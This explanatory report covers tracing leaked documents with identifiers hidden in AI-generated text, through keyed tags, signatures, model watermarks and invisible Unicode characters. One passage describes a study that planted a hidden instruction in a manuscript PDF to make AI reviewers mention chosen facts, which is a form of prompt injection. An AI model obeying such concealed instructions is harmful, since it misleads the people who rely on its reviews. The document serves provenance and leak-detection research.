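# Tracing leaked documents with identifiers hidden in AI-generated text

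## What a canary token in text is, and how a leak is traced with it

A canary token is a unique item that someone plants in data so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. In a text, the planted item is an identifier, a value that identifies an organisation, a file, a copy or a recipient. A mark is the hidden change or pattern that carries the identifier, and an ordinary reader should not notice it. Intelligence agencies have done something similar by hand for decades with the canary trap, in which they give each suspect a slightly different version of a document and wait to see which one leaks.

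Suppose a firm has a language model write a 600-word memo about office closures and sends it to 1,000 recipients. A week later the text appears on a public forum, with no file attached and no name on it. If all the copies were identical, the firm can't tell from the text alone whose copy it was. With a different identifier in each copy, someone who knows how to extract the identifier can look it up in the firm's registry (the list of valid identifiers) and find who received that copy.

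Telling 1,000 copies apart takes only ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. The hard part is making those bits survive whatever changes are made to the text between the recipient's inbox and the forum.

### Tokens that call home, and marks that travel in the text

Many people know the term canary token from a different tool, which sends an alert over the internet. Canarytokens' *MS Word Token* describes a typical example, a Word document that alerts its owner whenever someone opens it in Microsoft Office. The file contains a unique internet address, which the computer looks up (a DNS query) when Word opens the file. The computer may then contact the server at that address. Nobody else has a reason to contact the address, so a request means that someone has opened the file.

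According to Canary, the commercial service from the security company Thinkst, these documents work most reliably where their owner controls the installed applications and the internet access. The alert from a web address of this kind includes the public network address of the machine that contacted it. The alert from a Google document with a token in it includes the viewer's username if the viewer has signed in, according to Canary.

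A file that sends an alert when opened is unsuitable for the memo. All 1,000 recipients have to open it, so the firm would get at least 1,000 alerts and learn nothing from them. Canary advises its customers to put such files where legitimate users will not come across them, which works for a decoy but not for a memo that everyone must read. If the leaker copies the text into a forum post, the clipboard takes the characters and perhaps some formatting, but the mechanism that contacts the server stays in the file, so the post cannot trigger an alert.

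*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) lists further cases where callbacks fail. The reader may be offline, use an anonymising network, or give the file to a service that strips out active content, as AI services typically do when they take in a document.

The two types overlap slightly. Canary also supplies fake Amazon Web Services credentials, which are plain text and survive copying. They raise an alert only when somebody tries to use them, however, and a document such as a memo about office closures gives readers no reason to use login credentials.

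A passive mark is part of the plain text itself, so it stays with the text through a clipboard, an email or a chat window unless something along the way destroys it. Because the mark sends no signal, the firm learns about a leak only when someone obtains the leaked text and checks it for the mark.

Ordinary file metadata, the notes about author and origin stored with a file's content, does not solve this problem. The EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content asks providers to include signed metadata in images, audio, video and PDFs. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code makes an exception for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. For text, the code relies on a watermark in the words themselves, and it exempts passages under 200 tokens, the word-sized units in which models write.

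### Who is involved

In this example, the firm owns the memo and wants to trace it, and the model writes the text. It matters a good deal who runs the model. A firm that rents one from an AI vendor receives finished text and has little control over how the model chose the words, but a firm that runs an open model on its own machines can change every step of that process.

The recipient of a copy may not be the one who leaks it. An assistant with access to a director's mailbox could leak the director's copy, and so could malware that has copied a shared drive.

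The verifier, who can be the organisation itself, an AI vendor or a third party, extracts the payload (the exact string of bits hidden in the text) and checks it. In the design that Raz and colleagues tested, the verifier needs the extraction program and a way to check the result, but no advance access to the organisation's files. They assume that the leaker may know that such marks exist, and even the general methods, but does not have the secret key or the organisation's chosen settings.

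### What the identifier can name

An identifier can name the organisation, the file or copy, or the recipient, and each of these asks something different of the firm.

If the firm only wants an outside verifier to recognise the memo as its property, all 1,000 copies can carry the same identifier. An identifier specific to the file also shows that the text came from this memo and not from last month's. Raz and colleagues serve both purposes with one value, which they compute from the organisation's key and a label for the file, such as its path.

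To identify a recipient, the firm has to make 1,000 different copies and record who received each one. The mark identifies only the copy, and the firm's record links that copy to a person. The mark can't show whether that person leaked it.

If the model writes the memo once and the firm sends the same text to everyone, any pattern in the model's word choices is the same in all 1,000 copies and can identify at most the organisation or the file. To trace a leak to a recipient, the firm must have the model write 1,000 versions or change each copy afterwards. Changing copies afterwards is fast when the marks are invisible or look-alike characters. Raz and colleagues needed less than a millisecond per document, so marking all 1,000 copies would take about a second.

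The watermarks that large AI vendors have introduced in 2026 identify none of these things. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that nobody can trace the mark to a person, an organisation or a conversation. It is a presence watermark, a statistical pattern showing only that a given model probably wrote or processed the text. EU law has required machine-readable marking from new systems since 2 August 2026, and Bristows' *The European Commission’s Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 December 2026 as the end of the transition period for systems already on the market. The firm's memo may therefore carry a presence watermark whether or not the firm wanted one. On the leaked copy, the watermark would show only that the firm's model had probably written or processed the memo, which the firm already knew.

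### When somebody checks

In the memo case, the firm runs the check itself after the text has appeared in public, and it has plenty of time. It knows which memo it is looking at and has only 1,000 candidates to consider. But it can't control what condition the text is in. The forum may have reformatted it, and the leaker may have posted only two paragraphs out of ten.

A filter can also check for the token when someone submits the text to an AI service, for instance to have it summarised. The filter runs before the text reaches the model, and it can block the request or notify the organisation. An AI vendor can run the filter, or a company can run its own on a proxy, a server that its employees' requests pass through.

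This sort of upload is common. Raz and colleagues cite the Samsung employees who pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT in March 2023, after which the company banned generative AI tools. They also cite the security company Cyberhaven, which classified as sensitive 34.8% of the data workers submitted to AI tools. A vendor's filter has to do a much larger search than the firm with its one memo, because it must check text from all its users for the marks of many organisations. The registry in the study's tests held ten million identifiers, from 1,000 organisations with 10,000 files each.

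The firm may also find a marked text in its own systems. For example, an administrator might find three paragraphs of the memo in a shared folder that outside contractors can open. Nothing has become public yet, and the mark can show whose copy the paragraphs came from. This is probably the easiest case to check, because the firm has its own keys and the original to compare against. Checking is harder if the document belongs to someone else, such as a file that a new employee brought from a competitor, because the firm can then read the mark only if the competitor has shared a way to check it.

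A firm may be unable to check a leaked document for marks in a model's word choices, because the vendor may not give it access to the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes watermark detection as a private preview, open to bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, media and researchers, and to selected enterprises that must check their own Claude output to comply with the EU's AI Act. A firm with a leaked memo might not qualify.

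### How a model picks words, and what keys, hashes and Unicode do

For language models, "token" has a different meaning. It is a word or piece of a word, and the model writes by choosing tokens one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the small, older model that Raz and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The 600-word memo is roughly 800 tokens long.

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Then, in the sampling step, the program that runs the model uses a random number to draw one token according to those probabilities. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that describes the weather as cold and something else. "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely continuations, while "sugary" is not, and for most readers it makes no difference which of the likely words appears.

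Entropy measures how much free choice there is at such a step. The formula is H = −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and the only other has 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Another of Anthropic's examples is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" fits next, so the entropy is close to zero.

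When a mark is hidden in word choice, each token can carry, on average, no more hidden bits than the entropy of the model's choice, unless the model departs from its usual wording. Even ten bits can be hard to fit into an 800-token memo about office closures, because the memo is full of dates, addresses and job titles, where the model has almost no choice. A leaker who quotes one paragraph also copies only part of the mark.

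A secret key is a long random value known only to the people who add and check the marks. A watermark uses the key in place of the ordinary random number when choosing words. Anthropic's version combines the key with the previous few words and uses the result to choose the next one. Single words still look random, but someone with the key can test whether a long run of them matches the key. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) defines language-model watermarks as methods in which a key changes how the model generates text and a detector looks for the resulting correlation between the key and the text.

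A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the input. If the firm hashes its secret key together with a copy's number, it gets an identifier that outsiders cannot predict.

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is U+0430. Most readers cannot tell them apart on a screen, but a program can distinguish them by their numbers. Unicode also contains several kinds of space and characters with no visible width. All of these can be used to encode the bits of a hidden identifier.

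### Four places to hide the identifier

The hiding places differ mainly in what the organisation, or someone acting for it, has to control.

| Hiding place | What someone must control | What happens to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible or look-alike characters | The finished text | Software alters characters in each copy before sending; the visible words stay the same |
| Wording of a generated decoy | The generator | A model writes a fake memo whose word choices encode the identifier |
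| Word choices of ordinary model output | The sampling step | The system running the model steers its choices while it writes the real memo |
| Differences of content between copies | The facts in each copy | Each recipient gets a different combination of details |

A firm that writes its memos with a vendor's chatbot can use character marks or differences in content without the vendor's help. It can also generate a decoy with a small model of its own. To control the chatbot's word choices in the real memo, it needs the vendor's cooperation. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can opt in to a watermark, but being able to turn a watermark on is not the same as being able to choose what it encodes. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes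 text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

Copies can be marked by differences in content without access to the model's workings. *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a code from pairs of facts, each of which the marked document supports. Each copy's code selects one fact from each pair, so ten pairs would give every recipient of the memo a different combination.

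They wanted to know whether an AI system had read a particular copy of a manuscript when it wrote a review, not who had leaked a document. They hid an instruction in the PDF asking the AI reviewer to mention the selected facts, and then looked for those facts in the review.

### Other uses of the name

The term canary is also used for two other practices. One tests whether a developer has trained a model on a given dataset. The owner puts a distinctive string into the data and later looks for signs that the model has learned it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) presents a version for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. The method plants cues and matching replies throughout a document. An auditor later gives the model the cues and, if enough of the planted replies come back,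 concludes that the document was in the training data. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour, so the auditor doesn't need to find a leaked copy of the document.

The other use is detecting leaks of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. A developer can put a random string in those instructions and check the model's answers for it. If the string appears, at least part of the prompt has leaked. The string does not need to identify a recipient, and it does not need to be invisible, since users are not meant to see any of the surrounding text.

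## Making the identifier: keys, tags and signatures

The simplest identifier for the office-closures memo is a serial number. Recipient 417 gets copy 417, and the software hides that number in the copy as ten bits, 0110100001. This works as long as the extraction program reads every bit correctly and nobody cheats.

If the program misreads the last bit, it gets 416, and the firm accuses the wrong person. Almost any ten-bit value matches a recipient, because the firm has assigned 1,000 of the 1,024 possible values. Unmarked texts can also lead to false accusations, since some extraction programs return a result for any text. Raz and colleagues ran their decoder for generated decoys on unmarked Wikipedia articles, and it returned a string of bytes in all 200 trials. If the firm read ten bits from each such string as a serial number, about 98% would match a recipient.

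Serial numbers are also easy to forge. A recipient who works out the encoding and finds 417 in a copy can change it to 418 and frame a colleague. Serial numbers raise privacy concerns too. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting hidden messages that would otherwise link directly to a user's identity.

A better identifier is long enough that a random string practically never matches a valid one. The firm computes it from a secret, so outsiders can't make valid identifiers themselves. Raz and colleagues built two versions.

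### A tag from a shared key

One version uses HMAC, a standard method for hashing data with a secret key, to turn the file's label into a tag, a short string that only someone with the key can compute. The memo's label has to include the copy number, such as "office-closures/copy-417", so that each copy gets its own tag.

Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, give this formula:

HMAC(K, label) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ label))

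H is the hash function, here SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. The sign ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The program pads the key K with zeros to 64 bytes, then combines it using ⊕ with two fixed strings, ipad and opad, to make two different keys. The inner hash is computed from the ipad key joined to the label, and the outer hash from the opad key joined to the inner hash.

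If the program hashed the key followed by the label, with no outer hash, someone with one valid SHA-256 result could compute a valid result for a longer label without knowing the key.

Raz and colleagues keep the first 16 bytes (128 bits) of the output as the tag. This just meets the recommendation of Krawczyk and colleagues to keep at least half of the hash's output and never less than 80 bits. Raz and colleagues put a two-byte length field containing the number 16 in front of the tag, so that the extraction program can read the right number of bytes. The payload is therefore 18 bytes, or 144 bits.

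To check a payload, the verifier looks up the tag in the registry. A random 128-bit string has a chance of 2^-128 of matching any particular tag. With ten million tags in the registry, the chance of matching at least one is at most

10^7 × 2^-128 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-32.

A vendor that checked a trillion texts a day for a thousand years would have roughly a one in 100 trillion chance of even one false match. Raz and colleagues also found no false matches in 800 trials across both of their versions, but a test of that size could only rule out error rates above roughly 0.4%, so the assurance comes from the calculation. That calculation covers only accidental matches, and somebody could still copy a genuine mark into another text.

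### A signature that anyone can check

HMAC uses the same key to make and check tags. With a digital signature, the organisation signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Raz and colleagues hash the file's label with SHA-256, keep only the first four bytes, and sign those with the Ed25519 signature scheme. The 64-byte signature, the four-byte hash and a two-byte length field make a payload of 70 bytes, or 560 bits.

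Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, specify how Ed25519 works. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which a program can add together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. Everyone uses the same starting point, B. The organisation has a secret number s, and its public key is the point A = sB. To sign a message M, here the four-byte hash, its software does the following:

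1. It computes a number r by hashing M with a further secret value derived from the private key, and then the point R = rB.
2. It hashes R, A and M together to get a number h.
3. It computes S = r + hs, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large prime.

The signature consists of R and S, each 32 bytes long. The verifier recomputes h and checks that SB = R + hA (the specification multiplies both sides by eight). The two sides are equal for a genuine signature because (r + hs)B = rB + h(sB). A forger who doesn't know s has no feasible way to find an S that satisfies the equation.

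Many signature schemes need a fresh random number for every signature. Ed25519 computes this number by hashing, so the same file always gets the same signature, and the organisation can regenerate a lost signature. Josefsson and Liusvaara put Ed25519's strength at around 128 bits, but note that a large enough quantum computer would break it.

### Two files with the same hash

The signature is strong, but the four-byte hash that names the file is short. Four bytes can take 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion. That sounds like plenty for 10,000 files, but a clash can occur between any two of them, and 10,000 files form about 50 million pairs. For n files, the chance that at least two share a hash is approximately

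1 − e^(−n(n−1) / (2 × 2^32)).

This gives about 1% for 10,000 files and about 69% for 100,000 files. For the memo's 1,000 copies, it is about 1 in 8,600.

Two files with the same hash also have the same signature. The signature is still valid, so the verifier can tell which organisation the text belongs to, but nobody can tell from the mark which of the two files leaked. A firm can avoid this by comparing hashes before it issues a file and changing the label if two match. It could also use an eight-byte hash, which would add four bytes to the payload and cut the risk of a clash among 100,000 files to about one in 3.7 billion. A plain counter would also work, because the signature already prevents forgery.

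Another drawback of the short hash is that it uses no secret key, so anyone who extracts the payload can hash likely file names and check for a match. With an HMAC tag, only someone with the key can test guesses this way.

### Who can create a valid mark

An AI vendor that holds the firm's HMAC key can compute a valid tag for any file label, including labels for files that don't exist. Giving the vendor only the list of tags is safer because it can't compute tags for new files. However, the vendor, or anyone who steals the list, can still hide any listed tag in a text of their choice. The firm could reduce this risk by supplying a hash of each tag instead. The vendor could then recognise a tag when it arrived in an upload, but could not work out the tag beforehand.

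A vendor that holds only a public key can check signatures but cannot make new ones. This matters most when the verifier is an outsider, such as a journalist or a court. *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a detection key stays secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the detector, but if the owner publishes it, a forger may use it to imitate the mark.

Raz and colleagues derive the Ed25519 key pair from the same organisation key that they use for HMAC. If a firm combined the two versions and gave a vendor this key to check tags, the vendor could also create signatures. Using separate keys for HMAC and Ed25519 avoids this problem.

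### Keeping the registry and changing keys

With HMAC tags, the firm has to send the vendor an update whenever it marks a new document. Raz and colleagues suggest that a firm might also replace its marks, for example every two weeks, which would require more updates. The main difficulty is keeping 1,000 organisations' lists complete and secure. Storing them is easy, since ten million 16-byte tags need only 160 megabytes.

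With signatures, the vendor needs a 32-byte public key for each organisation, or 32 kilobytes for all 1,000, and it can check a new document without hearing from the firm first. But the payload does not name the organisation, so the vendor may have to try every key. The firm still needs its own record of which hash belongs to which file or recipient.

Raz and colleagues found that the longer payload increased the time to create a model-generated decoy from 1.2 to 3.6 seconds and reduced the share of these decoys that their program could decode from 99% to 82%. They attribute the failures to odd characters in GPT-2's vocabulary, which are more likely to appear in a longer text, and expect a larger model with a cleaner vocabulary to do much better.

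Krawczyk and colleagues recommend changing HMAC keys periodically to limit the damage if one becomes known, but they don't specify an interval. Documents already in circulation still carry marks made with the old key, so the verifier has to keep the old tags, or the old public key, for as long as the firm wants to trace those documents.

A stolen signing key is a harder problem because the signature contains no date, so the verifier can't tell marks made before the theft from those the thief made afterwards. Withdrawing the public key would make the verifier reject both. A dated list of every file the firm had signed would help, but the firm would then have to maintain a registry again. With HMAC, the firm can delete individual tags from the list.

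### Why ordinary model output carries shorter identifiers

Neither payload fits easily into a watermark in a model's ordinary word choices. Each hidden bit only slightly influences the wording, so the detector has to combine evidence from many tokens to read it, and a longer identifier leaves less evidence for each bit. *ArcMark* (2026) measures success by whether the whole message is recovered, since one wrong bit can change its meaning.

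*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested identifiers of 12 to 64 bits. The table shows how often these were recovered from unedited 200-token texts, alongside the chance that a random value matches a registered identifier.

| Identifier | Chance match, 1,000 registered | Chance match, 10 million registered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.5% | Too few values | 99.0% |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 million | 0.23% | 89.4% |
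| 48 bits | 1 in 280 billion | 1 in 28 million | 57.8% |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 quadrillion | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 25.6% |

Longer texts can carry more bits. At 500 tokens, Park and colleagues recovered 89.3% of 64-bit identifiers. If capacity grew in proportion to length, the 800-token memo could carry about 100 bits, less than the 144-bit HMAC payload and far less than the 560-bit signed one. The memo would probably carry even less because its wording is predictable.

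*MC²Mark* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further and hid up to 512 bits, the length of an Ed25519 signature, in texts of length 512. Its detector read 87% to 93% of the bits correctly, depending on the type of text. That is impressive for a watermark, but it leaves between 37 and 65 wrong bits on average, and a single wrong bit invalidates a signature. For 128 bits, the length of the HMAC tag, bit accuracy was between 94.5% and 99.6%. If errors were independent, even the highest accuracy would give a fully correct tag only about 56% of the time. Error correction could fix some of the wrong bits, but it requires extra bits, and the text already has too little room for them.

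Researchers have nevertheless put full signatures into model output. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, use rejection sampling, in which the program discards candidate passages until it gets one that encodes the required bits. They add error correction for stretches where the model has little choice of words. Their detector contains no secret, so anyone can run it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a design that signs each block of text and hides the signature in the next block. This ties the signature to the words, whereas Raz and colleagues sign only a hash of the file's label. An ordinary signature would fail if anyone changed a word of the signed block, so the design uses a type that tolerates some changes. Fu and colleagues consider approaches fragile if they must recover a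 long string exactly, because edits, cuts and predictable passages can damage it.

Most designs use a short identifier. *HiMark* (2026), for example, hides 32 bits in 300 tokens. The memo needs only ten bits, so a 32-bit identifier leaves most values unused, and a misread identifier will usually match nobody.

The firm gives up cryptographic proof in exchange. According to Quarkslab, a security company, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI generally advises against tags shorter than 96 bits. The agency tolerates 64 bits only if nobody checks more than 2^20 tags, about a million, with one key. A 32-bit value is well below both limits. With ten million identifiers in the registry, about one random value in 430 would match one of them, so a detector must first establish that the text contains a watermark.

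When the identifier is a short number that a registry links to a recipient, the watermark key protects against forgery. An outsider without the key can't easily write a text that decodes to a chosen identifier. But in most designs the key used to read the mark also helps to write it, so the firm has to trust everyone who can run the detector, as well as whoever maintains the registry.

Fu and colleagues put the signature in the registry instead of the text. The issuer signs a record containing a 32-bit payload and a hash of the context in which it is valid. The text only has to provide enough statistical evidence for one of the signed records, and anyone can check both the evidence and the signature. A forger can't add a record without the private key. However, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can compute how each word counts as evidence, a forger could write new text that points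 to a record the issuer has already signed.

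## Hiding the identifier in invisible or look-alike characters

The 18-byte payload with the tag and the 70-byte payload with the signature both fit into the office-closures memo if the firm hides them in the memo's characters without changing the wording. Raz and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: swapping ordinary spaces for others that look the same, inserting characters that have no width, and swapping Latin letters for look-alike Cyrillic ones.

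Hiding the byte 74, which is 01001010 in binary, in the sentence "The Leeds office will close" shows how each method works.

### Four look-alike spaces

This method uses four unusual spaces, so each space in the text can carry two bits.

| Digit | Space | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Punctuation space | U+2008 |
| 1 | Thin space | U+2009 |
| 2 | Narrow no-break space | U+202F |
| 3 | Medium mathematical space | U+205F |

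The program repeatedly divides the byte by four and keeps the remainders. Dividing 74 by 4 gives 18, remainder 2. Dividing 18 gives 4, remainder 2, then 4 gives 1, remainder 0, and 1 gives 0, remainder 1. The digits are therefore 2, 2, 0, 1. The program replaces the first two spaces in the sentence with narrow no-break spaces, the third with a punctuation space and the fourth with a thin space.

To read the byte, a program collects the unusual spaces in order and computes 2 + 2×4 + 0×16 + 1×64 = 74. It skips ordinary spaces, so even the digit 0 needs its own unusual space.

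Raz and colleagues adapted this method from *Innamark* (Hellmeier, Norkowski and colleagues, 2025), which explains the choice of characters. Unicode has 17 spaces with a visible width. Hellmeier and colleagues compared each with the ordinary space and tested them in text files, Word documents, PDFs, emails and Microsoft Teams chats. Only five were both inconspicuous and reliable in most of these. The four-per-em space is almost exactly as wide as an ordinary one, but it failed in Word, PDF and email.

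Innamark repeats the hidden message until the text runs out of spaces, and it separates the repeats with the fifth space that passed, the three-per-em space. Raz and colleagues write the message only once, at the beginning, so it is lost if a leaker posts only the second half of the memo. With Innamark, each repeat of a 16-byte tag would take 69 spaces: one for the separator, four for a byte of settings and 64 for the tag. The 600-word memo would hold eight complete repeats, and any unbroken passage of about 140 words would contain at least one.

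### Zero-width characters

Unicode also has characters that take up no room on the screen. They have ordinary uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian. Raz and colleagues use four of them as the digits 0 to 3, so the byte 74 is again written as 2, 2, 0, 1. But here the program inserts the characters between the existing ones instead of replacing any.

It also spreads them out. If there are n characters to insert and m gaps to put them in, character number i goes into gap number i × m / n, rounded down, with both counts starting from zero. The sentence has 27 characters including spaces, and so 26 gaps. The four invisible characters go into gaps 0, 6, 13 and 19, shown here as numbers in brackets:

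T(2)he Lee(2)ds offi(0)ce wil(1)l close

Some older tools put the whole message in one place. StegCloak, for example, inserts it after a single space. A message of any length then fits into any text, but a quotation that leaves out that spot contains none of the message.

### Cyrillic twins

Raz and colleagues limit the letter swaps to 18 pairs of Latin and Cyrillic letters that look identical in common fonts. The Latin letters are a, c, e, o, p, x and y in lower case and A, B, C, E, H, K, M, O, P, T and X in capitals. Each letter can carry one bit. The program keeps the Latin letter for a 0 and replaces it with the Cyrillic one for a 1.

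The first eight suitable letters in the sentence are T, e, e, e, o, c, e and c. The byte is 01001010, so the second, fifth and seventh of these letters become Cyrillic. They are the "e" in "The" and the "o" and "e" in "office".

Here an unchanged letter also carries information, so the decoder has to read every suitable letter from the start of the text. Cyrillic look-alikes already in the text would cause decoding errors, so the encoder first replaces them with Latin letters. This would damage a memo that quoted a Russian name or address in Cyrillic.

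### How much text a payload needs

| Encoding | 18-byte payload (144 bits) | 70-byte payload (560 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike spaces | 72 spaces, about 75 words | 280 spaces, about 280 words |
| Zero-width characters, one per gap | 72 gaps, about 12 words | 280 gaps, about 50 words |
| Cyrillic letters | 144 suitable letters, about 400 characters | 560 suitable letters, about 1,500 characters |

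The figures for letter swaps are based on the estimate by Raz and colleagues that 35–40% of the characters in typical English are suitable. A 144-bit tag therefore needs between 360 (144 / 0.40) and 411 (144 / 0.35) characters of text, or roughly 65 words. About half of the bits in a random-looking tag are zeros, so only about 72 letters change.

For spaces, Raz and colleagues calculate the capacity in bytes by dividing the number of spaces by 4, rounding down, and subtracting 2 bytes for the length field. The memo has about 599 spaces, so it can carry 147 bytes, more than twice the 68 bytes needed for a signature and file hash.

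Raz and colleagues give a much lower capacity of about 23 bytes for 500 words, because they assume that a text of 500 words has about 100 spaces. That can't be right for ordinary English, which has about one space per word, enough for a 500-word text to carry 122 bytes. Their assumption also conflicts with their own test, where the 70-byte payload needed 280 spaces and fitted into all 100 texts of about 3,000 characters.

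A measurement by Hellmeier and colleagues supports the higher figure. They hid the longest possible message in each of a million Wikipedia articles, which averaged about 2,514 characters, and fitted in 93 bytes on average. That takes nearly 380 spaces, or one for every six or seven characters. (They report the result as 0.04 bits per character, but their procedure counted bytes, so the true figure is about 0.3 bits.)

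A firm that only wants to tell 1,000 copies apart, and is content with a bare serial number, needs five spaces.

### Why this suits finished documents

All three encodings work on a finished text, whether an employee, a chatbot or a law firm wrote it. The firm marking the copies needs no language model and can have the memo approved once beforehand. Hellmeier and colleagues point out that keeping the wording unchanged matters for legal texts, where even replacing a word with a synonym can change the legal effect.

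A firm can use all three encodings in the same copy, because one changes spaces, another changes letters and the third only adds characters. Each carries the full payload, so the verifier needs only one to survive, and they fail under different kinds of text clean-up. When Raz and colleagues marked a document in all three ways, the signature payload took only 0.2 milliseconds longer than the HMAC payload.

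### Morse code in song lyrics

The best-documented use of character marks comes from a lawsuit. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe lyrics, suspected that the lyrics Google displayed above search results came from Genius's pages. In its complaint, Genius (2019) described how it used apostrophes to test this.

In selected songs, Genius made the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes curly and the rest straight. With straight apostrophes read as dots and curly ones as dashes, the first 22 spell "REDHANDED" in Morse code. Even if each apostrophe were curly or straight at random, only about one text in four million would have that pattern.

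Between October and December 2018, Genius marked 301 new songs. Google displayed lyrics for 271 of them, and 116 of those, or 43%, contained the pattern. Google identified LyricFind, which licenses lyrics to it, as the source of the examples Genius had sent. LyricFind's chief executive denied taking lyrics from Genius. Genius gave every visitor the same mark, so the mark could show that text had come from Genius but not who had copied it.

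*The Wall Street Journal* reported on the dispute in June 2019, and according to Genius the apostrophe pattern then disappeared from Google's results. In August 2019, Genius devised a second mark and kept it secret. This mark replaced the 15th, 16th, 19th and 25th spaces of a song with four-per-em spaces. Starting at the 15th space, the pattern spells "GENIUS" in Morse code, with four-per-em spaces as dashes and ordinary spaces as dots. Genius put both marks into some songs, and Google's version had often lost the apostrophes but kept the spaces.

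Genius took this as a sign that somebody was hiding the copying. Or somebody may have started tidying up apostrophes in all lyrics after the article appeared, but that would not explain how the secret mark got there. Google's lawyers replied that the company had done nothing wrong and that its partners had assured it that they did not take lyrics from Genius.

Genius lost its case against Google despite this evidence. A lower court blocked its breach-of-contract claims, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2023 (Brittain, 2023, *US Supreme Court lets Google win stand against Genius suit*).

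### Spaces in Tesla's emails

Elon Musk described a simpler code in an October 2022 Twitter reply quoted by NDTV. He wrote that Tesla had identified a leaker by sending everyone emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. One space can stand for 0 and two for 1. The Intercept (2022) calculated that nine sentences, each with its own choice of spacing, allow 512 versions, enough for a company that reportedly had fewer than 400 employees at the time of the 2008 leak. For the memo's 1,000 recipients, the firm would need ten such choices.

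It is not clear that Tesla found the leaker this way. The Intercept lists other accounts. Ashlee Vance wrote in a 2015 biography that Musk retyped the leaked letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of similar size. *The Sunday Times* and the website Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier.

Gawker also reported in 2009 that Musk had sent employees emails with small differences in wording, such as "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. That attempt failed when Tesla's general counsel apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could then compare his copy with their own, or leak his instead.

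### What readers and software notice

A marked copy looks unchanged to readers, but software processes the altered characters as different text. A search for "office" may miss the word if two of its letters are Cyrillic or an invisible character splits it, and a spelling checker may underline the word. A web address with a Cyrillic letter can lead to the wrong site or to none, and a password copied from a marked document may not work.

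Program code is even more fragile. Python, for example, rejects a thin space between two words of code, and it treats a variable name with a Cyrillic "a" as a different variable. Raz and colleagues propose their marks for file shares that include source code and configuration files, but tested the character marks only on prose. Their encoders for spaces and letters fill the first suitable positions, even inside code, addresses or passwords, so a firm would have to exclude those itself.

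Hellmeier and colleagues warn that their spaces might also cause problems for screen readers and automatic translation, but they leave the question to future research. Letter swaps are probably worse for screen readers, since speech software may mispronounce a word that mixes two alphabets or read some of its letters separately. Among 1,000 recipients, a few probably use a screen reader, and they may hear the mark even though other recipients can't see it.

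Anyone who inspects the characters will find the mark quickly. A few lines of code can list every unusual character in a document, and a text marked with Innamark contains no ordinary spaces at all. Someone moving through the text with the arrow keys can notice zero-width characters without any special tool, because the cursor seems to stick. Hellmeier and colleagues tested ten methods this way, and the cursor moved normally only with the three that replace characters one for one. A larger file can also reveal the mark. In UTF-8, the most common text encoding, an ordinary space takes one byte and each look-alike takes three, so the HMAC payload adds 144 bytes.

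Raz and colleagues don't claim that their marks would escape a targeted statistical test. They rely on how much work it would take to check every file in a large collection, but a recipient of the memo has only one to check.

### Unusual spaces in ChatGPT's output

In 2025, reports of odd spaces in ChatGPT's answers led some people to suspect that OpenAI was marking text in this way. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, Rumi Technologies found narrow no-break spaces in the output of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in longer texts such as essays. OpenAI told Rumi that the spaces were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" (training that rewards a model for good answers), not a watermark. Aragon Research considers the placement too systematic to be random. But a quirk learned in training would also be systematic, so a regular pattern alone does not show that the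 spaces encode anything.

On OpenAI's forum, a user replying to Patrik reported that GPT-5 also produced the spaces. The spaces made text look compressed in the user's application, so the user began telling the model not to produce them.

Narrow no-break spaces left in a memo by a chatbot could also interfere with a firm's own marks, because Raz and colleagues' code uses this character as the digit 2. The decoder would read the chatbot's spaces as extra digits and get the wrong payload. The marking program can prevent this by replacing them with ordinary spaces before adding the marks.

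## Generating a decoy document whose wording carries the identifier

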